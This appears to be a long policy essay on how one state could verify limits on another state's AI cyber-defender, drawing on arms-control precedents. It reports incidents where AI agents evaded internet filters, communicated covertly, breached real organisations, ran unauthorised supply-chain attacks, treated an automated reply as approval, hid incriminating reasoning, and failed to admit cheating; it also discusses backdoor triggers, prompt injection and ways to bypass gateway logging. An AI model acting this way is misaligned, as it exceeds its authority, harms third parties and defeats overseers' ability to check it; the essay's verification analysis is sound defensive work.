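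Even in export control, knowing where a chip is does not establish who uses it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Some Chinese firms rent computing power abroad without importing a single chip. In November 2026 the Commerce Department responded with rules that require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A perfect location check would not resolve American officials' worry about a chip abroad that serves a user in China, or B's worry about a chip in A that attacks a machine in B.

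### Which networks the defender can contact

A limit on the defender's connections would matter more to B than a limit on where its chips are. A could limit these connections in at least four ways.

| Limit | What the defender could still do | What B could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical isolation | Study code and write patches for people to carry out of the building | Inspectors found no cable or radio link |
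| One-way link into the building | Watch A's networks and raise alarms | The link has no hardware for sending anything back |
| Bandwidth cap | Send commands, but only a limited amount of data | The link cannot carry more than the cap |
| Logged gateway | Act on any machine on a list of permitted addresses | Where the traffic through the gateway went next |

Physical isolation is the easiest limit to inspect because any connection is a violation. Inspectors don't have to read any messages, so A's secrets are fairly safe. But isolation would make the defender very slow. If intruders move within eight minutes, as in Elastic's research, a technician carrying a patch across town on a disk would often arrive too late.

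A one-way link solves part of this. The simplest version has a light source at the sending end and a light sensor at the receiving end, with no fibre going back. The defender can detect an intruder in a hospital's network within seconds, but a person still has to read the alarm and disconnect the computer. If A can accept that delay, this may be the best compromise available, because B can confirm the limit by inspecting simple hardware. B would still have to monitor what people physically carried out, because a patch on a disk can spread as far as one sent over a cable.

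A bandwidth cap makes it hard to copy a model out over the network but does little to stop outgoing commands. At 10 kilobytes per second, copying out a 200-gigabyte model would take about 230 days, but if a command takes one kilobyte, the same link could carry 864,000 commands a day. The cap would protect A from a thief, or from a defender that tried to copy itself elsewhere, but it would not protect B from an attack. It also does not stop A from physically carrying a copy out of the building.

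A will probably insist on a gateway, a machine through which all traffic has to pass, because only this option lets the defender do its whole job. The gateway blocks any command whose destination is not on a list of permitted addresses and records what it lets through. If B's network taps hash the traffic, B can audit these records without receiving A's logs in full.

The gateway records only the next machine to receive the command. If that machine is a server in A that forwards the command to a power station in B, the entry will show a permitted domestic address. B could ask for the server's records, but the server may have passed the command to another server. To be sure where each action took effect, B would have to trace it through the networks of A's hospitals, banks and telephone companies, which A can't allow.

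A second connection that bypasses the gateway defeats all four limits. Suppose every command the gateway recorded yesterday went to a machine in A, but another cable ran out through the basement. Even if the log is genuine and complete, B could audit every entry and find nothing wrong, because the forbidden traffic never went through the gateway. B has to search the building instead. Its inspectors would need to trace every cable, look for radio equipment, and leave people or sensors behind to stop A from adding a connection later.

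B could not detect the missing traffic by comparing the text the chips generated with what the gateway carried. Agents generate a lot of text while working through a problem, and most of it never leaves the building, so a large difference would be normal. A few thousand hidden commands would be too few to notice within it.

### Boundaries that failed in 2026

So far A has been the one cheating. In 2026 several boundaries failed even though the companies that set them wanted them to hold.

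The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company only found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

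The victim therefore went public four days before the owner knew. If the agents had belonged to A's defender and Hugging Face had been a hospital in B, B might have called A on 16 July to ask for an explanation. A would have denied everything in good faith. After learning that the denial was false, B would probably not have believed A's next one.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that the tests went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest ones three to four months after they happened. One of the models published a malicious package in PyPI, a public software library, and 15 systems ran it. As with the patch that travelled from A's capital to the water company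 in B, other people's computers can carry an action across a boundary that the model itself never has to cross.

OpenAI noticed a smaller failure in September much sooner. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and had reported the incident by 25 September, as the Press Trust of India described in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

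These cases don't show how often boundaries fail, because nobody has published the number of runs in which the boundaries held. A test of hacking skill also gives a model unusual encouragement to break into things. But a defender AI would have the same skills and would need far more connections to real networks than a test system does. Both companies also had full access to their own records, whereas B would have much less access and would be trying to detect the same failures from another country.

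### Deleting PlugX inside one country

Governments have already run defensive operations limited to computers in one country. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed a version of the PlugX malware from computers in the United States. According to court documents, the Chinese government had paid a group of hackers to develop this version, which the group used to control other people's computers and steal information from them. The owners were typically unaware of the infection.

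The infected machines received commands from a control server. Courthouse News reports that the French security company Sekoia discovered the server in September 2023 and that French police had control of the infrastructure by July 2024. PlugX already contained a command that made it delete its own files, stop running and remove itself, so whoever controlled the server could clean an infected computer by sending that command.

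Before sending the command, the FBI tested that it worked, left the computer's legitimate functions alone and collected none of the owner's content. In August 2024 the Justice Department and the FBI obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. The warrants authorised deletion only from computers in the United States, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. By then the FBI had cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks, and it arranged for internet providers to notify the owners.

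That may not have been every infected machine in the country. Vumetric's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) reports that at least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the control server since September 2023. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one computer can use many addresses over a year and some owners may have removed the program themselves.

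The warrants did not cover infected computers abroad. French authorities had begun their own clean-up in July 2024 and shared the method with other countries through Europol, the EU's police agency. The news post *FBI deletes PlugX malware from over 4,200 computers* names six countries, including France, where the French clean-up had removed the program from some devices. All six are in Europe, although the hackers had also targeted governments and businesses in Asia. The Justice Department gave no figure for the infections that remained abroad.

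The operation had a narrow purpose, a tested command, a legal boundary and an end date, so it was about as well limited as a defensive operation is likely to be. But nothing in the command itself confined it to the United States. It also worked on computers in Austria and Portugal, and the FBI stayed within the border by choosing which machines to send it to. An American court could supervise that choice, but China would have had to rely on the FBI's account of it. If the FBI had also cleaned a computer in Shanghai, the program would have deleted itself and probably left little evidence.

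The safeguards also took time. About eleven months passed between the discovery of the server and the first warrant, although the court was surely not the only cause of the delay. A defender that has eight minutes to act can't apply for a warrant each time, so A would have to give it standing permission to act on domestic machines. B would then have one broad rule to check instead of nine dated orders.

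The French part of the operation suggests another way to deal with infections abroad. France gave the method to other governments, and the FBI tested the command before using it, even though it came from an ally. A could give B a repair for B's engineers to examine and run on their own machines, so A's defender would never have to cross the border. B would have to test the repair much more thoroughly than the FBI tested the command, and a rogue AI running on a server in B could use that time to move.

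## Limits on permitted actions

The FBI sent every infected computer the same tested command. State A could similarly fix which operations its defender may carry out on any machine it reaches. How much State B could confirm depends on whether A enforces this limit outside the model, for instance with a list of allowed commands, or trains the model to refuse to attack.

### Filters and training

With an external limit, the model only proposes commands. A separate program, the filter, compares each proposal with a rule file and passes on only the commands that the file allows. A's rule file might permit only scan, patch and isolate commands. A can also withhold credentials (passwords and keys) so that the defender cannot log in to a hospital's patient records.

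A trained limit is part of the model's weights. The developer rewards the model for refusing to attack until it usually refuses. Training can have a very large effect, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber showed, but nobody can read the rule in the weights.

| What B wants to confirm | External limit | Trained limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which program is running | Yes, from the hashes of the filter and its rule file | Yes, from the hash of the weights |
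| What the rules are | Yes, by reading the rule file | Only what the developer intended, from its written guidelines |
| How it performed in tests | Yes, and a simple filter needs fewer tests | Yes, but only for the situations in the tests |
| What it will do in every case | Which commands it will pass, but not everything they can cause | No |

The last row matters most for B. A filter can be short enough for B's engineers to read in full, but "install a patch" permits almost any change to a machine if the file doesn't specify whose patches are allowed. A could allow only patches that the software's maker has signed, but then a defender that found a new flaw would have to wait for the maker to sign a patch.

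The filter also has to withstand attacks by the model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, attacked a fictional company's simulated network. They started without any credentials for the network's Windows systems and had to recover an administrator's scrambled password. Both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run with the newer Astra model cost $168.

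The network was small, some protections were off and no security team defended it. A mistake in a router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models were also told to break in, whereas A's defender would not be. Even so, withholding a password is a weak limit on a model that can obtain one. The filter is software and may have flaws, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test of its ability to write attacks.

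B would have to rely mainly on tests to verify a trained limit. Suppose B gives the defender 3,000 tasks that tempt it to attack, and it never does. If the tests are independent and resemble real work, B can be 95% confident that the defender attacks in fewer than about one in 1,000 such tasks. But if each of A's 100,000 agents met one such task a day, they could still attack up to about 100 times a day on average.

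A model may also behave differently outside the test. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this danger to a logic bomb, malicious code that does nothing until it is triggered. If A had trained its defender to attack only after reading a secret phrase, B could run a million tests without ever using that phrase.

Other people can also interfere with a trained limit. A defender has to read files that intruders wrote, and those files may contain instructions meant for the model, known as prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of such attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. At that rate, an attacker who tried 10,000 times would still succeed about 21 times. A filter could still block any resulting command that was not on the list, so A has good reason to use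 both kinds of limit.

### How often models left their scope

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether it would attack systems it had no permission to touch (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The model's task was to complete a test of hacking skill. Other language models simulated all of its surroundings, so nothing it did could reach a real machine. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to see what Astra would attempt without them.

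According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the older GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

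The model often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A's engineers should not rely on a model to decide whether a person has approved an action. A filter that blocks actions until it receives a signed approval would be safer.

The percentages exclude attacks that the models began but did not complete, and other kinds of forbidden act. AISI based the tests on earlier incidents, so the results are weak evidence of how often Astra would carry out such attacks in ordinary work. They also do not describe the product customers use, which has its classifiers on. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour in response.

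OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them difficult or impossible tasks, without the released product's safeguards, and checked whether they went beyond their authorized target. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

Two other sets of results for GPT-5.6 Sol fall between or below these figures. In an earlier AISI test, the model attempted something out of scope or expressly forbidden in 12.6% of runs, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI also ran 122 tests in which the models had live internet access and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). In those tests, the limit was only a written instruction. According to OpenAI, the prompt named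 the permitted networks and several forbidden systems but did not specify how the agents could use the open internet.

The same model exceeded its scope in 3% to 48% of runs, depending on the task, the instructions and what the testers counted. If A could choose which result to show B, it would choose the lowest rate. OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

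B would want to write its own tests and keep them secret until the day they are run. A might refuse, because any test that got past the defender's training would also show B how to misuse the defender. Questioning the model would be a poor substitute, since models in the earlier AISI test often failed to admit that they had cheated. Reading their written reasoning may not help much either, since OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

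### Scanning, patching, isolating and deleting

Even a perfect filter can enforce only the rules in its rule file. A command that is defensive on one machine may be an attack on another, so even if B could watch every command that A's defender sends, B might not be able to tell from the commands alone which ones were attacks.

When the defender scans a network, it sends messages to each machine to find out what software the machine runs and where it might be weak. An intruder sends the same messages, so B could not tell a defensive scan from an intruder's by watching. Knowing whether the network's owner had agreed to the scan would help. But even a scan the owner agreed to could reveal a flaw in a program that hospitals in both countries use, and the defender would then also have a way into B's hospitals.

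Some searches for flaws need no permission because the code is public. The UK Government gave its teams AI models to look for flaws in code it had already published, and it acknowledges that attackers can exploit the same openness. For scanning, B therefore also needs to know what A did with the flaws it found. If A reported them to the software's maker for repair, that is good evidence of a defensive purpose, though A could report most of them and keep some secret.

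Patching is easier to judge, because a patch is a file that B's engineers can examine. They could compare the old program with the new one to see whether the change closed a hole or opened one, although they might miss a carefully hidden flaw. They would also need to know whether the machine's owner wanted the patch. Even a well-made patch can hurt B, because anyone who compares the two versions can work out where the hole was. If A patches its own machines on Monday and warns B on Friday, B's machines are exposed for four days.

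If the defender isolated a server, B could see the disconnection but not the reason for it. B would need evidence that the server was already infected, which might require A to hand over some of its logs. B may not care about a server that only A's citizens use, but it would care about one in A that a bank in B depends on. A rule that reconnected such servers after an hour, unless a person renewed the order, would reduce the harm from mistakes and abuses.

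Deleting code on a foreign server is the most dangerous of the four. The same command that removes a rogue AI from a server in B could also remove the software that runs B's railways. B would need to know what the code was to tell the difference, but the deletion may have destroyed the best evidence. A could save a copy first, but B might suspect that A had faked it.

B does already know whether it gave permission. A's rule file could forbid any action on a server in B unless B had signed an approval with its own key. The filter would then only have to check a signature, and nobody would have to work out A's motives. But the delay in getting approval would help the rogue, as it would with a repair that B runs itself.

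### Defence-only military AI

Aarne and Petrie propose a similar limit for armed forces in their 2025 report on international uses of flexHEG, the sealed box with a guarantee processor. They suggest that states could verify that one another's military AI is configured only for defence. The states would first agree on what counts as a defensive configuration, and the guarantee processor could then confirm that a system was running it. Aarne and Petrie also consider cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical machine such as a drone.

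Aarne and Petrie have their own doubts about strikes on an adversary's territory. A country under missile attack may have good defensive reasons to destroy launchers on the attacker's soil. The other side would see an offensive weapon if the agreed configuration allowed such strikes, but a country that feared missile attacks might refuse to sign if it forbade them. State A would face the same choice about whether to allow strikes on a rogue AI on a server in State B. A guarantee processor could prove which configuration A had chosen, but A and B would still have to agree on what counts as defence.

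### Committing to restraint

If A cannot prove that its system is purely defensive, it could try to convince B that it would not use the system to attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could do this if it were the first country to have AI that outperformed people at most mental work. They worry that a frightened rival might start a war to stop the United States from getting such AI. They define restraint as deciding not to threaten another country's survival even if AI made that easy. This is less than B wants, since A could black out several of B's cities without threatening B's survival.

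A costly signal uses some kind of cost to show or change a state's intentions, whereas a foreclosure guarantee makes the feared attack very difficult or impossible.

| Way of committing | What A might do | Why B might still worry |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Promise in public, so that breaking the promise damages its reputation | The gains from an attack could be larger |
| Sunk costs | Spend heavily now to show good intentions | An aggressive state would spend the money too |
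| Instalment costs | Accept continuing costs, whatever it does later | An aggressive state would accept these too |
| Reducible costs | Keep chips in another country, which could seize them after an attack | The loss might be too small, or A might take the chips back |
| Foreclosure guarantees | Build AI that is unable or unwilling to attack | Nobody knows how to do this reliably, and hidden systems would escape it |

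A simple model in the paper's appendix shows why promises are weak. Let *V* be what an aggressive A would gain by using its advantage against B, and let *m* be the penalty for breaking its promise. An aggressive A will keep the promise only if

*V* ≤ *m*

Suppose *V* is 100, *m* is 30, and A would lose 10 if B attacked preventively. A peaceful A would sincerely promise restraint, but an aggressive A would make the same promise to avoid B's attack, then break it for a net gain of 70. Since both would promise, B learns nothing from the promise.

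Sunk costs would not deter an attack either. If the aggressive A had paid the 30 in advance, it would end up with 70 by attacking and −30 by holding back, so it would still gain 100 by attacking. The penalty has to depend on what A does later and be very large.

Patell and Guest add two complications. Powerful AI could make a country so rich that a penalty which looks enormous today would hardly matter. A's intentions could also change, because new leaders replace old ones and great power may change the people who hold it.

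For the near future, they suggest combining several weaker measures. Diplomats could keep explaining what the country wants. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more control over secret weapons programmes, covert action and first strikes.

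Such laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and that lasts more than a week, or that the president expects to last that long. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end much sooner.

### Active shields

Some of the paper's ideas are much more speculative. One is automatic degradation, in which a first strike by A would trigger the locking or destruction of important assets of its own, such as AI systems or military data centres. Another is the active shield, an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler. An active shield is a weapon with built-in constraints that limit or prevent its use for attack. It might, for example, be able to fire only after an enemy has attacked. It would have to meet three conditions:

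- B is confident that the weapon really is a shield, that A cannot tamper with it and that A is not building replacements without the constraints.
- Shields make up a large enough share of A's arsenal that the remaining weapons don't frighten B.
- Neither side can easily deceive the shield about whether an attack has taken place.

The third condition would be especially hard for a defender AI to meet. A could stage an attack on itself to unlock the shield, and B could disguise a real attack to keep it locked. A rogue AI could also unlock the shield against B by attacking A from servers in B.

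Patell and Guest think a geographical limit might be easier to agree on and harder to fool, because the weapon only has to determine its own location. This makes sense for a missile but is less helpful for software, whose commands can pass through any number of machines. Locks on nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, but they stop an individual from firing without authorization, while B fears what A's government might authorize.

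The limits on a shield or a restricted model also have to carry over to its next version. A defender that refuses to attack might still help A's engineers build a successor that doesn't refuse, or do scientific research that leads to a weapon with no AI in it. Patell and Guest suggest that each model could refuse to help build an unrestricted successor, but they think this would be extremely difficult. Such a refusal could also stop developers from correcting a model that had gone wrong.

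Nobody has worked out how a state could make these commitments without encouraging its rivals to demand unreasonable ones, how several states could make them together, or whether restraint would work better than keeping AI capabilities balanced between countries. Researchers also still need ways to make models follow their specifications, to verify claims about them and to make them hard to deceive.

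Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure what AI will make possible or what the leading state wants. The rival may then need only enough reassurance to make a preventive war look like a bad idea. B might accept a limit on A's defender for the same reason, as long as B could bear the consequences of being wrong.

### The launchers at Aegis Ashore

The United States and Russia have had a long dispute over whether a defensive system, Aegis Ashore, was limited to defence. Aegis Ashore is a land-based version of the system that American warships use to shoot down missiles. The United States built one site in Romania, which became operational in 2016, and later another in Poland. The sites use a version of the Mk 41 launcher, which on warships can fire both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles.

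Russia claimed that the launchers on land could fire Tomahawks too. It said this violated the INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The United States denied this, saying Aegis Ashore lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to launch cruise missiles.

Russia could not check this from outside, because missing software in a launcher gives off nothing that an instrument could measure. Inspectors under the same treaty had an easier task telling the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had an identical first stage, but inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons they gave off, as Help Net Security recounts.

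The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States test-fired a land-based cruise missile from a Mk 41 launcher. The Pentagon said the tested system was not the same as Aegis Ashore, so the test did not contradict the American denial. But it showed that a launcher of the same family could fire a cruise missile from land once equipped to do so.

In January 2022, while Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine, the United States offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the two sites. In return, it wanted similar access to two missile bases of its choosing in Russia. It made the offer in a written reply to Russian demands, and the Spanish newspaper El País published the reply in early February. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and the United States suspended its arms-control talks with Russia. The offer lapsed before the two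 countries had agreed on a procedure, and no inspection took place under it.

An inspection could have shown that no Tomahawks were there on the day of the visit, but it would not have resolved Russia's complaint that the launchers could fire them. B could have the same complaint about A's defender. B's inspectors might confirm that the rule file allows only scanning, patching and isolation, and still worry that the model behind the filter can do much more.

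## How quickly a limit can be lifted

An inspection confirms a limit only for the day of the visit. Its value to State B therefore depends on State A's breakout time, which is how long State A would need to remove the limit and gain the capability that the limit ruled out.

The limits in the earlier examples differ enormously in this respect. The times below are rough estimates for State A, from fastest to slowest.

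| Limit | How A would lift it | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Rule file or list of permitted addresses | Edit the file | Seconds |
| Trained refusal to attack | Load a version of the model that doesn't refuse | Minutes, if A already has one |
| Physical isolation or a one-way link | Connect a cable | Hours |
| Cap on computing power | Load the defender onto civilian chips | One night |
| Location of the chips | Move them by truck | Days or weeks |
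| Cap on computing power | Buy and install more chips | Months |

The cap on computing power appears twice because A can break it in two ways, and a cheat will choose the faster one. If the cap covers only the defender's own data centres, its breakout time is one night, no matter how long chip makers take to deliver.

If A has to lift several limits before it can attack, the slowest one to lift determines how long A needs. An isolated defender needs both a new rule file and a cable before it can be used to attack, so this takes A hours rather than seconds. A cap on computing power that takes months to break adds nothing to this delay if A can do enough damage with the chips it already has.

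### A delay that suits both states

B doesn't need a limit that lasts for ever, only enough warning to protect itself. A needs to be able to lift the limit before a rogue AI has done damage that nobody can undo. Whether one delay can satisfy both states depends on four lengths of time:

- *L* is the time A takes to lift the limit.
- *D* is the time B takes to notice that A has started.
- *R* is the time B then needs to protect itself.
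- *H* is the time the rogue needs to do irreparable harm.

B is reassured if *L* is at least *D* + *R*. The defender is useful in an emergency if *L* is no longer than *H*. Both can be true only if

*D* + *R* ≤ *H*

This condition is simple arithmetic, not an established result from the study of arms control, but it shows what a workable delay would require.

Suppose the rogue needs 72 hours to finish, and B needs 168 hours' warning because it takes one day to notice and six days to respond. Then no delay works for both A and B. With a delay of 168 hours, the rogue finishes 96 hours before A can release the defender. With a delay of 72 hours, A can release the defender 96 hours before B is ready.

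If B notices within one hour and responds within 48, it needs only 49 hours' warning. Any delay between 49 and 72 hours then satisfies both states. At 60 hours, for example, B would be ready 11 hours early, and the defender would have 12 hours left to stop the rogue.

Even in this case, A has less time than it seems, because it can't start lifting the limit until it knows about the rogue. If A finds out after 24 hours, only 48 remain, but B needs 49. The defender also needs time to work after A releases it. If that takes 12 hours, the longest useful delay falls from 72 hours to 60, even if A spots the rogue immediately.

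Noticing within an hour would also be very fast. The attack on Hugging Face began nine days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. If B waits for evidence of an attack, it could easily miss a deadline of 72 hours. B would need a signal from the limit itself, such as a chip's failure to respond to B's challenges, or a request that A must file before the delay begins.

B has more control over its response time. If it can already disconnect its power stations from the internet at an hour's notice, *R* is small and A's delay can be short. B might therefore gain more from improving its own defences than from demanding a longer delay for A.

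The condition doesn't cover a hidden defender, which has no limit to lift. A defender's everyday work also couldn't wait 49 hours, since intruders may use stolen credentials within minutes. Scanning, patching and isolating machines in A would have to be permitted all the time, and the delay would apply only to exceptional powers, such as disabling a server abroad.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

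The United States and the Soviet Union once agreed on verified limits for anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which defend a country by shooting down incoming missiles. Each country relied on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and a country with a good enough ABM system might strike first and then shoot down the missiles the other side had left. Each would also build more missiles to get through the other's defenses. In May 1972 they signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), which banned both from defending their whole territory.

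The treaty combined the three kinds of limit that A might accept for its defender.

| Kind of limit | Rule in the treaty | Closest equivalent for A's defender |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | No more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles at each site | Cap on computing power |
| Place | Two sites on land, each within a circle of 150 km radius | Limit on reach |
| Capability | No rapid reloading, and no tests of other missiles in an anti-missile role | Limit on permitted actions |

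The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty at first allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defensive sites each, one to protect the capital and one to protect a field of long-range missiles. A protocol signed in 1974 cut this to one site each, which left each country with at most 100 deployed interceptors. The Soviet Union could defend Moscow, and the United States could defend a missile field.

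Several of the rules seem designed to lengthen breakout time. If 100 launchers could reload within minutes, they could fire several hundred interceptors, so the treaty banned automatic reloading. It also banned mobile launchers, which a country could have built in secret and brought out in a crisis. Each side checked compliance with its own satellites and other "national technical means", and neither had to admit inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal anything from it. They raised doubts about compliance in a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission.

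Radars were harder to limit, because a radar that gives early warning of an attack might also guide interceptors. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Radars take longer to build than any other part of an anti-missile network. A new one could therefore be the first sign that a country was building a forbidden defence, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* explained.

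In July 1983 an American spy satellite spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, it stood ten storeys high, and the Soviet Union had been building it for several years. Cloud and the long Arctic night can hinder satellites. A press report, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, put the site more than 450 miles (about 720 km) from the nearest border, which the radar didn't face. American officials feared that it was part of a nationwide defence.

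The United States noticed the radar years late but still had plenty of time, so in the timing condition *D* was very long but *L* was longer. The Los Angeles Times predicted that the radar would start working in 1987, about four years after its discovery, and the Soviet Union would also have needed many more interceptors to defend the whole country.

Getting rid of the radar took almost seven years. The Soviet Union stopped work on it in 1987 and let an American congressional team film the empty interior. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that the Soviet Union then offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded that the radar was "a clear violation". The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990)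 cites an American source who had seen evidence of dismantling only in the previous few days. If B responds to a breach by asking A to restore the limit, B may wait a long time, so *R* should consist of actions B can take alone.

According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), Shevardnadze told his American counterpart, James Baker, that the radar was for early warning and that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and to save money. If so, American officials had misjudged its purpose. But the rule depended on the radar's location rather than its purpose, so anyone with a map could see that it had been broken. B would want a rule like this for A's defender, but very few rules for software are this easy to check.

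### The 1997 agreements and the American withdrawal

By the 1990s the United States was developing defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty did not ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that Russia feared these systems could also stop its long-range missiles. Long-range missiles fly faster, so in September 1997 the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet republics signed agreements that used speed to distinguish permitted defences from banned ones.

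Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), an interceptor that never exceeded 3 km per second would fall outside the treaty's limits if its owner tested it only against targets that flew no faster than 5 km per second and had a range of no more than 3,500 km.

Faster interceptors were more contentious. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) applied the same limits to their test targets and banned interceptors based in space. Each country would also have to bring a new system under an information-sharing agreement at least 180 days before its first launch, then supply the information within 30 days, giving the other countries at least 150 days to study it. But each country would decide for itself whether its faster systems complied with the treaty. The countries also agreed not to deploy these systems for use against one another,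 but nobody could confirm this by radar or satellite. Both statements were to take effect only alongside a separate memorandum identifying which states had inherited the treaty from the Soviet Union.

Limits on testing make sense for missiles because other countries can track a test flight and measure its speed, and few generals would rely on an interceptor that nobody had tested. But if A agreed not to test its defender against copies of B's networks, it could still run such a test inside a data centre without B noticing.

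Either country could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. A year later, Boese summed up the result in *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty* as "No System, No Arms Race". The United States later began deploying interceptors in Alaska and California.

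So the legal limit ended well before the United States had the prohibited defence. Six months' notice was reassuring partly because construction would take much longer. A's defender, however, would already exist when A gave notice, and A could edit the rule file the same day. A notice period for software works only if A chooses to observe it, unless something physically makes A wait.

### Making the owner wait

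The best candidate for making A wait is flexHEG, the proposed chip enclosure with its own guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners could use it to bind their chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, with no way to withdraw early. The chips could prove to other states that the commitment was in force. A and B could take turns committing a small share of their chips, so that neither had to commit all of them at once and trust the other to do the same.

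They would also renew each commitment before it ran out. If A's commitment lasts 90 days and A is due to renew it on day 60, a missed renewal gives B 30 days' warning, far more than the 49 hours B needed in the example. But if a rogue appears on the first day, A can't loosen the rules for almost three months. Fixed terms therefore suit powers that A should not need even in an emergency, such as access to the networks that control B's nuclear weapons.

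The length of the term may also favour one party. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that states often use arms-control negotiations to pursue their own competitive aims, and that the parties may have different timetables. A might accept a two-year limit because it expects to have a much stronger defender by then.

For the remaining powers, the guarantee processor could run a countdown. A would file a request, the processor would notify B immediately, and the new rules would take effect 60 hours later. This would bring *D* close to zero for any breach that went through the lock.

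B's signature could shorten the wait. Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which the rules change only when every approver, probably a major state or bloc, has signed the update. If A and B were the approvers and a rogue threatened both, B could sign at once and A could release the defender within minutes. If B refused, A could still release it after 60 hours. Having these two delays would suit both states better than any single delay. But B would have to judge A's evidence in a hurry, and a rogue might provoke the request or exploit the wait.

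A could also release the defender in stages. At the odds used earlier for the cap on computing power, 1,000 agents would break into about one of B's networks a day, and B could repair ten a day. B could therefore let A release 1,000 agents immediately while the other 99,000 waited. This works only if B can tolerate losing one network, which it may not be able to do if that network runs a power station.

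Once the emergency is over, the limits have to come back. Petrie and colleagues point out that sending a chip a message to stop is unreliable, because the owner can block it. A licence that expires is safer, since the chip needs a new one to continue. A and B could sign an emergency licence for 24 hours, after which the defender would return to its ordinary rules unless they both signed again. But during those 24 hours the defender could have planted a backdoor in B's networks, which would remain after the licence expired.

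A would also want to know what happens if the ordinary rules expire and nobody renews them. Petrie and colleagues propose that the chip then fall back on a baseline ruleset, a minimum set of permitted work. A's baseline might be scanning, patching and isolation at home, so that a failed negotiation would not switch off its defence. But nobody could reliably force an owner to update the baseline, so any loophole in it might stay open.

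Aarne and Petrie also discuss ratchets, which let rules change in only one direction. Their version only lets rules become more permissive, which protects owners from abusive restrictions later. After a serious AI accident, for example, states might begin with a ban on all large computations and add exceptions as they learned what was safe. B would dislike this kind of ratchet on a defender because every loosening would be permanent. A ratchet that only allowed tightening would reassure B, but A could then never loosen the rules in an emergency.

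### Vetoes and wartime replacements

If A's chips need B's signature, B can demand something in return. Aarne and Petrie would have each set of rules expire after a fixed period, for example three months, so that everyone has to install the latest version. But if the approvers can't agree on the next version, every chip could lock when the current one expires. A state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

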